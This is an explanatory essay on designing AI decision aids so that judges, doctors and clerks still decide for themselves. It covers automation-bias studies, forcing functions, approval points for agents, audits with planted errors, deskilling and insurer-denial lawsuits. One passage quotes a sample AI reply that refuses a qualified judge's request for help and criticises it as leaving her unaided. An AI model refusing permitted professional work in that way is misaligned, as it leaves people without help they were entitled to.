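| Roofer's benefit appeal | The summary left out his bad days | He wants to persuade a person, and nobody can verify his pain |
| Prison sentence | Similar defendants get different sentences | Someone must weigh punishment against mercy and answer for it |
| Jury verdict in a murder trial | The software misjudged the evidence | Members of the public must agree to the conviction |

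Accuracy, speed and cost are nearly all that matter for the parking fine, so software could reasonably issue it and decide routine challenges. But a driver who stopped on a double yellow line because his passenger was having a heart attack may need an exception that nobody wrote into the rules, so he should be able to appeal to a person.

The small claim is similar as long as the dispute can be settled from the contract. If the claim depends on whether the seller took reasonable care, someone has to choose a standard. Two people who want a quick answer about £500 might still sensibly agree to let software choose it.

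The roofer's appeal is the hardest case in the table. He has a strong claim to a hearing before someone he could persuade, but he also needs money now. If the tribunal can hear him within a few weeks, the argument for a human judge is strong even if the software is more accurate. If he would have to wait nine months, insisting on a human judge could harm him more than an AI ruling would. This is especially true if the software could award the benefit immediately and a judge would hear him before any refusal took effect.

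Speed and low cost are much weaker reasons to give up human responsibility for a prison sentence or a murder verdict. Better software could help a judge see that she was about to impose 11 years where her colleagues would impose 6, or show jurors where two witnesses contradict each other. But if the law gives the defendant a jury, even a machine that was always right about who committed the murder couldn't replace it, because the machine wouldn't be twelve members of the public agreeing to punish him.

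## Designing the help so that the professional still decides

If a human judge should decide the roofer's appeal, the software has to help her without turning her ruling into a formality. The product team controls much of this by choosing whether she sees a recommendation, whether she sees it before or after she decides, and how easily she can check it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though mostly on doctors and paid online participants rather than judges.

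### Doctors who received faulty advice

Training alone doesn't seem to protect professionals from bad advice. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes.

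*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups used ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

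Experience helps professionals resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

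Bail judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores. But a draft ruling is more like a suggested diagnosis than a risk score, because a busy person can simply accept it.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that interrupts people as they make a decision, to make them think before accepting an answer. Clinicians already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

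The study's 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and got a quarter of the meals wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

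| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to bad suggestions. It made almost no difference overall, apparently because people also resisted some good advice. By a rough calculation from these averages, accuracy on the meals the AI got right was about 72% with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems more useful when the AI is often wrong.

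The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a team can reasonably choose between them by how much time they take. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 filing dates would add up to more than eight hours, which is hard to justify for a date that anyone can check. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion takes even longer, but a judge who has a duty to decide the roofer's case herself has to do that work anyway.

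Before the tribunal's tool shows a recommendation, it could ask her to write three lines giving her provisional result, the evidence that decided it and anything that might change her mind. Justice Tufte already works in roughly this order when he reaches his own conclusion before comparing it with Claude's.

A tool can also require the judge to write down her reasons, and it should do so whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation. If she has to explain only her rejections, she can save time on a busy afternoon by agreeing. The tool should put her reasons straight into her draft ruling so that she doesn't write them twice.

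Forcing is unpopular with users. In the meal experiment, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a team to remove the feature that was helping. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

Forcing designs don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. A tribunal would need to test a forcing design on its own judges before relying on it.

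### Sources, explanations and uncertainty

Explanations don't always help people notice bad advice. The people who picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time saw explanations. In five other studies with a total of 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

The designer can aim to make the summary of a file quick to check. Suppose the summary gives the roofer's walking distance as 50 metres. A link to the physiotherapist's sentence on page 212 would let the judge see within seconds that it includes the words "on good days". Three paragraphs on why the medical evidence supports refusal would give her more to read without making the summary any quicker to check.

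Showing the model's reasoning may not help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received biased answers from a language model often failed to improve their diagnoses, or made them worse. Revealing the model's reasoning afterwards didn't reduce this effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

Links can't show what a summary omits. The tool could list the documents it didn't use and the passages about walking that it left out, so that the judge at least knows where to look. What she sees first also matters. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 health professionals received AI summaries of a year of health data. The summaries gave them a quick overview, and they based their further exploration on it. The tribunal's tool might therefore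 open with the disputed question and the list of documents, and keep the summary one click away.

An AI's statement of uncertainty is more useful when it is specific. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, but this made no significant difference. A judge would have trouble using "78% confident" because nobody has a set of known right answers to test the figure against. If the AI instead wrote "The doctor's form does not say how often he can walk 50 metres", she would know what to ask.

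### Giving cues instead of an answer

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most "decision support" tools are misnamed, because they present doctors with ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctors' own judgment.

An alternative is to give *reasoning cues*, separate pieces of information that may each help with part of a decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried this with sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own tissues. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give sepsis patients, when to raise their blood pressure with drugs, and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics.

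The software compared each patient with 100 similar ones from hospital records. Depending on the version, the screen showed what was unusual about the patient, the predicted risk under a chosen treatment, what other doctors had done, or a direct recommendation. Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care talked through four difficult cases, three with AI and one without, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes.

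For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and 9 of those 12 prescribed them. Only 1 of the 6 doctors without AI considered them. A treatment could get a doctor's attention just by appearing on the screen, whatever the software predicted about it, so a list of options favors whatever is on it.

Another cue flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, although her notes showed that a recent scan had found no current disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue spent extra time looking for other signs of how her heart was working, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. The tribunal's software could prompt a similar check by pointing out that the doctor's form and the physiotherapist's note seem to conflict, leaving the judge to decide which to believe.

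Cues about what other professionals did are riskier. One doctor was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, but looked for another approach after seeing that almost nobody else had done so. The cue might have been a useful warning or just pressure to conform. Telling the judge in the roofer's case that most judges refused similar appeals would create the same pressure, though the appeal is supposed to depend on the roofer's own evidence.

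The study examined how doctors reasoned and did not test whether their patients would have done better. But it offers some support for letting people think first, because doctors said flags about unusual features would help only after they had formed their own impression.

### Narrowing the choices

A tool can also remove the options it rates worst and let the person choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). Each of the 1,600 participants played ten rounds of a wildfire game, putting out one burning square on a 10-by-10 map every turn.

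An AI scored each burning square from 0 to 1, and the game greyed out any square that scored too far below the best one. If the permitted gap is 0.1 and four squares score 1.00, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.60, the player can choose any of the first three. (The actual system also adds a small random amount to every score except the best.) With a gap of 0, the player essentially has to accept the AI's choice, and with a gap of 1 she can choose any burning square.

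With the gap at its best value, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% higher than people choosing freely and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. This is a clear case of complementarity, and players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, which people tend to do badly.

It would be hard to copy in the roofer's appeal, though. The researchers found the best gap by comparing thousands of games with known scores, and nobody can score a ruling on whether to believe a man about his pain. More importantly, if the software blocks an option, the judge can't overrule it, so part of the decision is no longer hers. She can only allow the appeal or refuse it, so blocking either option would leave her with nothing to decide.

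Narrowing the options works better for hearing dates. The software could grey out the days when the roofer's lawyer is unavailable, and the listing officer could pick from the others. The officer should still be able to restore a date, because the lawyer may be willing to move her appointment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The judge can also type a question, and the answer will depend partly on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. The table compares the December 2025 Model Spec with the January 2026 constitution.

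| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| User autonomy | Point out a likely mistake, but respect the user's decision; never steer users towards the model's own agenda | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and help them reason for themselves |
| Balanced evidence | Describe significant views fairly, with more attention to those that have good evidence | Give balanced information on contested questions, and by default don't volunteer opinions on divisive political issues |
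| Uncertainty | Express it when it matters to the user; a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer | Match confidence to the evidence, and don't give vague answers to avoid controversy |
| High-stakes advice | In fields such as law and medicine, give good information without regulated advice, and state the limits briefly | Give frank help that fits the person's situation, as a friend with professional knowledge would |

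The biggest difference is in the last row. Anthropic worries more openly that a cautious answer can fail someone who needed a direct one. It also accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

Neither company has written a rule for a judge who asks for a verdict, so applying these principles to her requires some inference. The decision about the roofer's entitlement is within her purview as a judge, but it isn't a choice about her own life. On reflection, she probably wouldn't endorse a habit of letting software decide whom to believe. It seems reasonable for the model to help her reach a decision without supplying one, while being direct about what the evidence shows.

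The tribunal's supplier doesn't have to depend on that inference. It could instruct the model not to recommend outcomes, since both companies let businesses that build on their models restrict what the models do, within limits. The supplier would then have to test whether the model complies, because these documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave and don't prove that they behave that way.

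### When a judge asks who should win

Suppose the judge opens the roofer's file twenty minutes before the hearing and types, "Who should win?" A bare verdict might read:

> The agency should win. The appellant can walk 50 metres, so he does not qualify.

This repeats the mistake in the summary and gives her no way to notice it. It would be a poor answer even if the agency deserved to win, because it includes no questions for her to ask the roofer when he comes in.

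A model could refuse instead:

> I can't help with judicial decisions. Please consult a qualified legal professional.

She is a qualified legal professional. The refusal may protect the supplier from blame, but it leaves her twenty minutes to read 300 pages, and she may not reach page 212.

A more useful answer sets out the issue, the evidence on each side and what would change the result:

> The appeal depends on whether he can walk 50 metres on most days. The agency relies on a form where his doctor answered "yes" to "Can he walk 50 metres?", but the form had no question about how often. His physiotherapist wrote that he can do it on good days, perhaps two a week (page 212). If you accept that, he cannot do it on most days, and he qualifies. The result would change if you find he has more good days than that. I found nothing else in the file about how often he can walk that far. You could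 ask him at the hearing or write to the doctor.

The judge can now check one page and ask one good question, but she still has to decide whether the physiotherapist was right and whether to believe the roofer.

This answer isn't neutral, and most readers would guess that it favours the roofer, but so does the evidence in the file. A model that invented a better argument for the agency would mislead the judge. A balanced answer presents the evidence each side has, even if one side has more. A court that follows Judge Hilliard's rule against using AI to apply law to facts would have to remove the sentence ending "he qualifies", although the judge would probably reach that conclusion almost immediately.

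The answer also depends on the software having found the physiotherapist's note on page 212. If it had missed the note, it could have written an equally tidy answer in the agency's favour, so she still needs the links and the list of unused documents.

She might reply, "Yes, but what would you do?" If the supplier has turned recommendations off, the model should tell her so. It shouldn't claim that the evidence is evenly balanced when it isn't.

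### Is it paternalistic to hold back a recommendation?

Some judges would find all this irritating, because they are experienced adults asking a simple question. If the software is right more often than the judge, withholding its answer could deprive the roofer of his benefit, and he never agreed to take that risk to keep her judgment independent.

However, "paternalistic" isn't quite the right word, because paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. A tribunal that turns off recommendations restricts the judge for the sake of someone else, in this case the roofer. It does the same when it stops her from hearing her cousin's appeal.

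The complaint that it is unhelpful is more serious. A doctor may ask which of two antibiotics is more likely to cure an infection. Her patient mostly wants the right drug, so if the software has proved better than doctors at choosing it, naming the drug is more useful than listing considerations. The roofer wants the right result too, but he also wants a chance to persuade the person who decides.

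For entitlement, the best compromise is probably to let the judge see a recommendation only after she has heard the roofer and recorded her provisional view. If the recommendation differs from her view, the software should show her the evidence behind it, in case she missed something. She will sometimes stick to a wrong first view that an earlier recommendation would have prevented, but she will have weighed his evidence for herself first.

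This wouldn't justify a credibility score, however late the judge saw it. The tribunal should also abandon the compromise if the evidence against it is strong enough. If it found that early recommendations prevented ten wrongful refusals in every 100 appeals and late ones prevented only two, it would struggle to justify the delay, because eight more people in every 100 appeals would be wrongly refused.

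### Where an agent should stop and ask

An agent that prepares the whole appeal acts without waiting for the judge's next question, so it needs *approval points*, which are steps where it must stop until a person agrees. The tribunal should place one before any action that is hard to undo and before any reserved decision. Issuing a ruling is both hard to undo and reserved. So is telling the roofer that his appeal was too late, if the tribunal's rules leave that decision to a clerk. A search for precedents needs no approval, since anyone can run it again.

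Ordinary letters can't be unsent either, so a clerk should read them before they go out. The agent might, for example, ask the roofer's doctor whether the roofer can walk 50 metres but not how often.

If the agent needs approval for every step, the person approving will probably learn to click "approve" without reading. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps on each of 200 appeals and asks a clerk to approve each step. At 15 seconds each, the 8,000 requests would take more than 33 hours. If one step in 500 contains a serious mistake, the clerk has to find 16 mistakes among 7,984 harmless requests. Approving without reading would save the clerk most of a working week, and any particular click would almost never lead to trouble. The tribunal's records would then show 8,000 human approvals, even though the clerk had reviewed very few of the steps.

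With three approval points per appeal, the clerk would get 600 prompts and could read the letters. The prompt should show the full text, the recipient and whether anyone can reverse the action. If it only says "Approve step 14?", the clerk can't see what they're approving. If the clerk doesn't answer, the letter should stay unsent.

A team can reduce the number of prompts further by making actions reversible. The agent can work on a copy of the file, and the system can hold routine emails for an hour before sending them. Anthropic's constitution similarly encourages Claude to keep working on long tasks and make its choices easy to reverse, but to be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI wants its agents to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to limit side effects.

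The tribunal shouldn't rely on the agent to pause before reserved decisions. If the agent's account has no permission to issue rulings, the agent can't issue one by mistake.

Another way to avoid constant prompts is to have the agent present a plan and ask for approval once, at the start. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether questions about a plan make people review it better. In an online experiment, 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

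The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the paper recommends that approach. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changed steps, not with the group that had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate review were about 55% lower with the assumption questions than with none. Participants reported about the same mental effort in all the groups, so the questions didn't seem to be a burden, but it's far from clear that they helped.

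A plan also leaves out details that matter. A careful clerk would approve the step "Request medical evidence from the appellant's doctor". The mistake comes later, in the wording of the letter the agent writes, so the clerk needs to see the letter as well.

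## Checking that people still judge once the tool is in use

After launch, a team needs measures that would change if people stopped checking. A clerk who reads every letter before approving it in March may be skimming by September. The tribunal's log would look the same in both months, because it records the clerk's clicks and not how carefully the clerk reads.

### Why the override rate misleads

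The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. Suppose software calculates 1,000 filing dates and gets 50 wrong, and two clerks each review all 1,000.

| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates corrected | 50 | 0 |
| Correct dates changed | 0 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors after review | 0 | 100 |

A dashboard would show a 5% override rate for both clerks, even though the first is perfect and the second has doubled the number of errors. The override rate is ec + (1 − e)f, where e is the error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate, and many combinations of the three give the same result. Among real bail judges, those who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

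A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the software may have improved or the judges may have stopped reading. Setting a target wouldn't help, because a clerk who has to change 5% of letters can meet it with trivial edits, such as moving commas.

### What to measure instead

To measure the catch rate, a team needs outputs that it knows are wrong, and the simplest way to get them is to plant errors. It could take summaries from closed appeals, check them against the full files, delete a phrase like "on good days" from some, and mix those with correct ones. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Judges should know that tests happen but not which files are tests. Closed appeals are safer than live ones because a missed error can't cause anyone to lose their benefit.

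The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and an invented case is much easier to spot than a missing "not". They should also be fairly rare. A judge who finds a mistake in every second summary will start reading more carefully than usual, and the test will overstate how well she catches errors in her normal work.

The correct outputs in the same set give the false override rate.

Time per case is easier to collect and exposes the worst failures. If a judge has a 300-page file open for 40 seconds before she signs, she hasn't read it. A long time proves much less, since she may have been doing something else while the file was open.

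Some decisions have no answer to check against, such as whether to believe the roofer. For these, the tribunal can compare decisions made with and without the AI. It picks some appeals at random and hides the software's recommendation from the judge, but still records it. If judges match the recommendation in 70% of appeals when they can't see it and 72% when they can, the software is hardly influencing the results. If the figure jumps from 70% to 95%, the software is deciding many of the appeals. The comparison doesn't show whether those decisions are better or worse than the ones judges would have made without it.

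### How many known errors a test needs

The usual formula for estimating a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a catch rate near 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 known errors. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 369. If the software is wrong 6% of the time, a team would have to check more than 1,500 outputs to find 92 natural errors, which is a good reason to plant errors instead.

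The false override rate needs a bigger sample because small differences in it matter. With an error rate of 6% and a catch rate of 40%, review reduces errors only if the clerk wrongly changes less than about 2.6% of the correct dates. Estimating a rate near 2% to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 correct outputs.

Ninety-two errors are enough to estimate the average catch rate across the tribunal but not to assess individual judges. With 20 judges, that is fewer than five errors each, and a judge whose true catch rate is 40% would miss five out of five about 8% of the time, so nobody should lose their job over such a result. Tracking change also takes more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%, the tribunal would need around 350 known errors in each period.

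### How the effect of a tool changes with use

A trial that lasts a week mostly measures how people treat a new tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes over repeated use. They recommend measuring several effects separately. Here are some invented results for judges in the sixth month of a trial:

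| Judge's experience of the tool | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 80% |
| Uses it for the first time | 86% |
| Has used it since month one | 82% |
| Used it for five months, then lost it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the tool's effect on a new user, here a gain of 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between a long-standing user and a new one, here a loss of 4 points. Together they give the overall effect, a gain of 2 points, which is usually the only effect a trial is designed to estimate. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Here it is −4 points, so the judges have become worse at working alone.

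If a tool does harm at first and helps later, judges should practise on old files before using it on real appeals. If it helps at first and the benefit then fades, as in the table, judges may be trusting it too much, or they may have become so annoyed with it that they ignore it. The numbers aren't enough to tell which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people. They also suggest refresher training, or showing recommendations only in cases where they're most likely to help.

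They propose a *stepped double wedge* design. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest either start using it or lose it at staggered, randomly assigned dates. With five periods, the design needs at least ten people, one for each schedule.

Many trials instead randomly decide, case by case, whether the person sees the advice, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. Each person then sees it in only some cases. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the software more often the more they use it. If the software is usually right, a case-by-case trial then understates the benefit of constant use. In another model, people trust the software less each time it makes a mistake, and the same kind of trial overstates the benefit. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin data found no sign that one case affected the next, though the researchers acknowledged that their test may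 have been too weak to detect an effect.

However, the double wedge needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 to estimate the overall effect more accurately than a case-by-case trial when habituation was strong, and about 833 when it was half as strong. The method also requires software that stays the same throughout and gives a single recommendation, which excludes most copilots. A tribunal with 20 judges can still use the idea by giving them the tool at staggered dates and then taking it away from a few for a fortnight. This would detect only large effects, which are the most important ones for the tribunal to know about.

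### Losing the skill to check

A negative skilling effect matters even if the tool never breaks down, because a judge needs much the same skill to notice that a summary has misused the physiotherapist's note as she does to find the note herself.

Some evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones,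 a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop for experienced doctors in three months, which is a reason for some caution. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. If the doctors were busier in the later months, or saw patients with fewer adenomas, the rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less actively on days without the software. Either way, adenomas are missed, but the remedies differ. Wang and Baiocchi, who cite the study, consider the evidence on whether deskilling occurs to be early.

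*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes later experiments by Shen and Tamkin with a stronger, randomised design. Developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. Unlike the Polish doctors, who may have lost a skill they already had, these developers failed to acquire a new one. For a tribunal, this suggests a risk that new judges who start with summaries may never learn to find their way around a 300-page file.

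A sensible precaution is for every judge to decide some appeals, perhaps one in ten, without the tool. If the tribunal picks these appeals at random, it can also use them to compare decisions made with and without AI.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

Even skilled reviewers need time, and software can produce drafts much faster than an organisation can hire people to check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes go into the product.

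The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although the researchers attribute a smaller increase, of 1.46 times, to AI in their main estimate. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
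| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of pull requests that got a written comment rose by roughly two thirds on these figures, but the number of pull requests tripled. Part of the shift was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

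The product's quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. There are at least two other possible explanations: the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Planting errors for reviewers to find could have tested both. The study also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and where developers chose when to start using it.

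He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. A tribunal can calculate in advance how many appeals a judge has time to review properly. If she needs 90 minutes for each and has 30 hours a week, she can handle 20. If software prepares 40 a week, she must either cut her review time to 45 minutes each or let the queue grow.

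Someone who approves work without comment may still have read it carefully. To check whether they did, Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI, much like an oral thesis examination. If they can't, work on it stops until they can, and after repeated failures the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

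This audit is only a proposal, but a tribunal could adapt it. A senior judge could pick a recent ruling and ask the judge who signed it why she thought the roofer could walk 50 metres on most days, and what the best evidence against that was. If she can't answer without opening the software, she probably didn't decide the point herself. But her answers wouldn't show whether her reasons were originally her own or learned from the draft. The senior judge would also have to avoid even suggesting how she should rule.

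### The disputes over denials by US health insurers

In several American lawsuits, patients allege that health insurers used automated tools to deny claims and that doctors' part in the decisions was a formality. No court has yet found that this happened.

The best-known case began in November 2023, when the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

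In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law blocked several of the claims but that the claims for breach of contract could continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case may depend on whether they did. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and disciplined its care coordinators, and how its internal AI board oversaw the tool. The court expressly put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

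That may take a while. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The two sides are also disputing whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

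The widely publicized "90% error rate" comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and UnitedHealth can't assume that they were right.

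The allegation most relevant to nominal review has had less attention. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is true, staff could formally disagree with the software but had a strong reason not to.

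According to the March order, a US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't establish that the software made the decisions or that the extra denials were wrong.

Drawing on internal documents and former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the company's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them. Patients suing Cigna allege in their complaint that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30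 October 2026 the patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people. Humana faces a suit much like the one against UnitedHealth, which also used nH Predict.

If the allegation about the speed of the refusals is true, it's strong evidence that no doctor reviewed the individual claims, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. It's much weaker evidence about how many patients should have been paid. A quick refusal can still be correct, since some claims fail for reasons that don't depend on the file, such as a test that the plan never covers.

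### Two criticisms of human oversight

Insurers and tribunals could respond to all this by requiring a person to review every decision. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and objects that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they're poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. He also objects that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that couldn't defend a tool on its own merits can say that an official will catch the tool's mistakes, without having to show that this happens.

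The vendor of the tribunal's hypothetical credibility score, for example, would probably fail if it had to defend a machine that detects lies from pauses in a man's voice. It could much more easily sell the score as "one input among many" for a judge who makes the final decision.

Green therefore argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

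In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the company behind it, even though the person had little control over what went wrong. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed a system that left the hardest moments to them and gave them few chances to prepare.

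The roofer's judge could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the ruling, and page 212 was in the file. If she had two hours and a link to the page and didn't look, she deserves much of the blame. If the tribunal gave her twenty minutes for each appeal because it had bought software to save time, the tribunal deserves more of it. A supplier that knew its summaries tended to drop qualifications and didn't warn anyone should be held responsible for that. The roofer shouldn't have to work out which of them to pursue, so the tribunal should correct the ruling first and decide who was to blame afterwards.

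Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from bad oversight, and that many reviewers will catch mistakes if they have enough time, the information they need and real authority to disagree. The EU's AI Act reflects this view by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Responsibility may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is consistent with Elish, who objects to blaming people who had no real chance to check.

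The reply is reasonable, but good conditions don't guarantee good review. In the ChatGPT trial, doctors trained in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions were faulty. So Green is right to ask for evidence from the particular tool and reviewers. His critics should want it too, since measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch is the best way to prove him wrong.

### A checklist, with a remedy for each failure

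| What review needs | Sign that it is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Judges sign sooner than they could have read the file | Reduce the number of cases per judge, or hire more judges |
| Information | Judges catch visible mistakes but miss planted omissions | Link each claim to its source and list what the summary left out |
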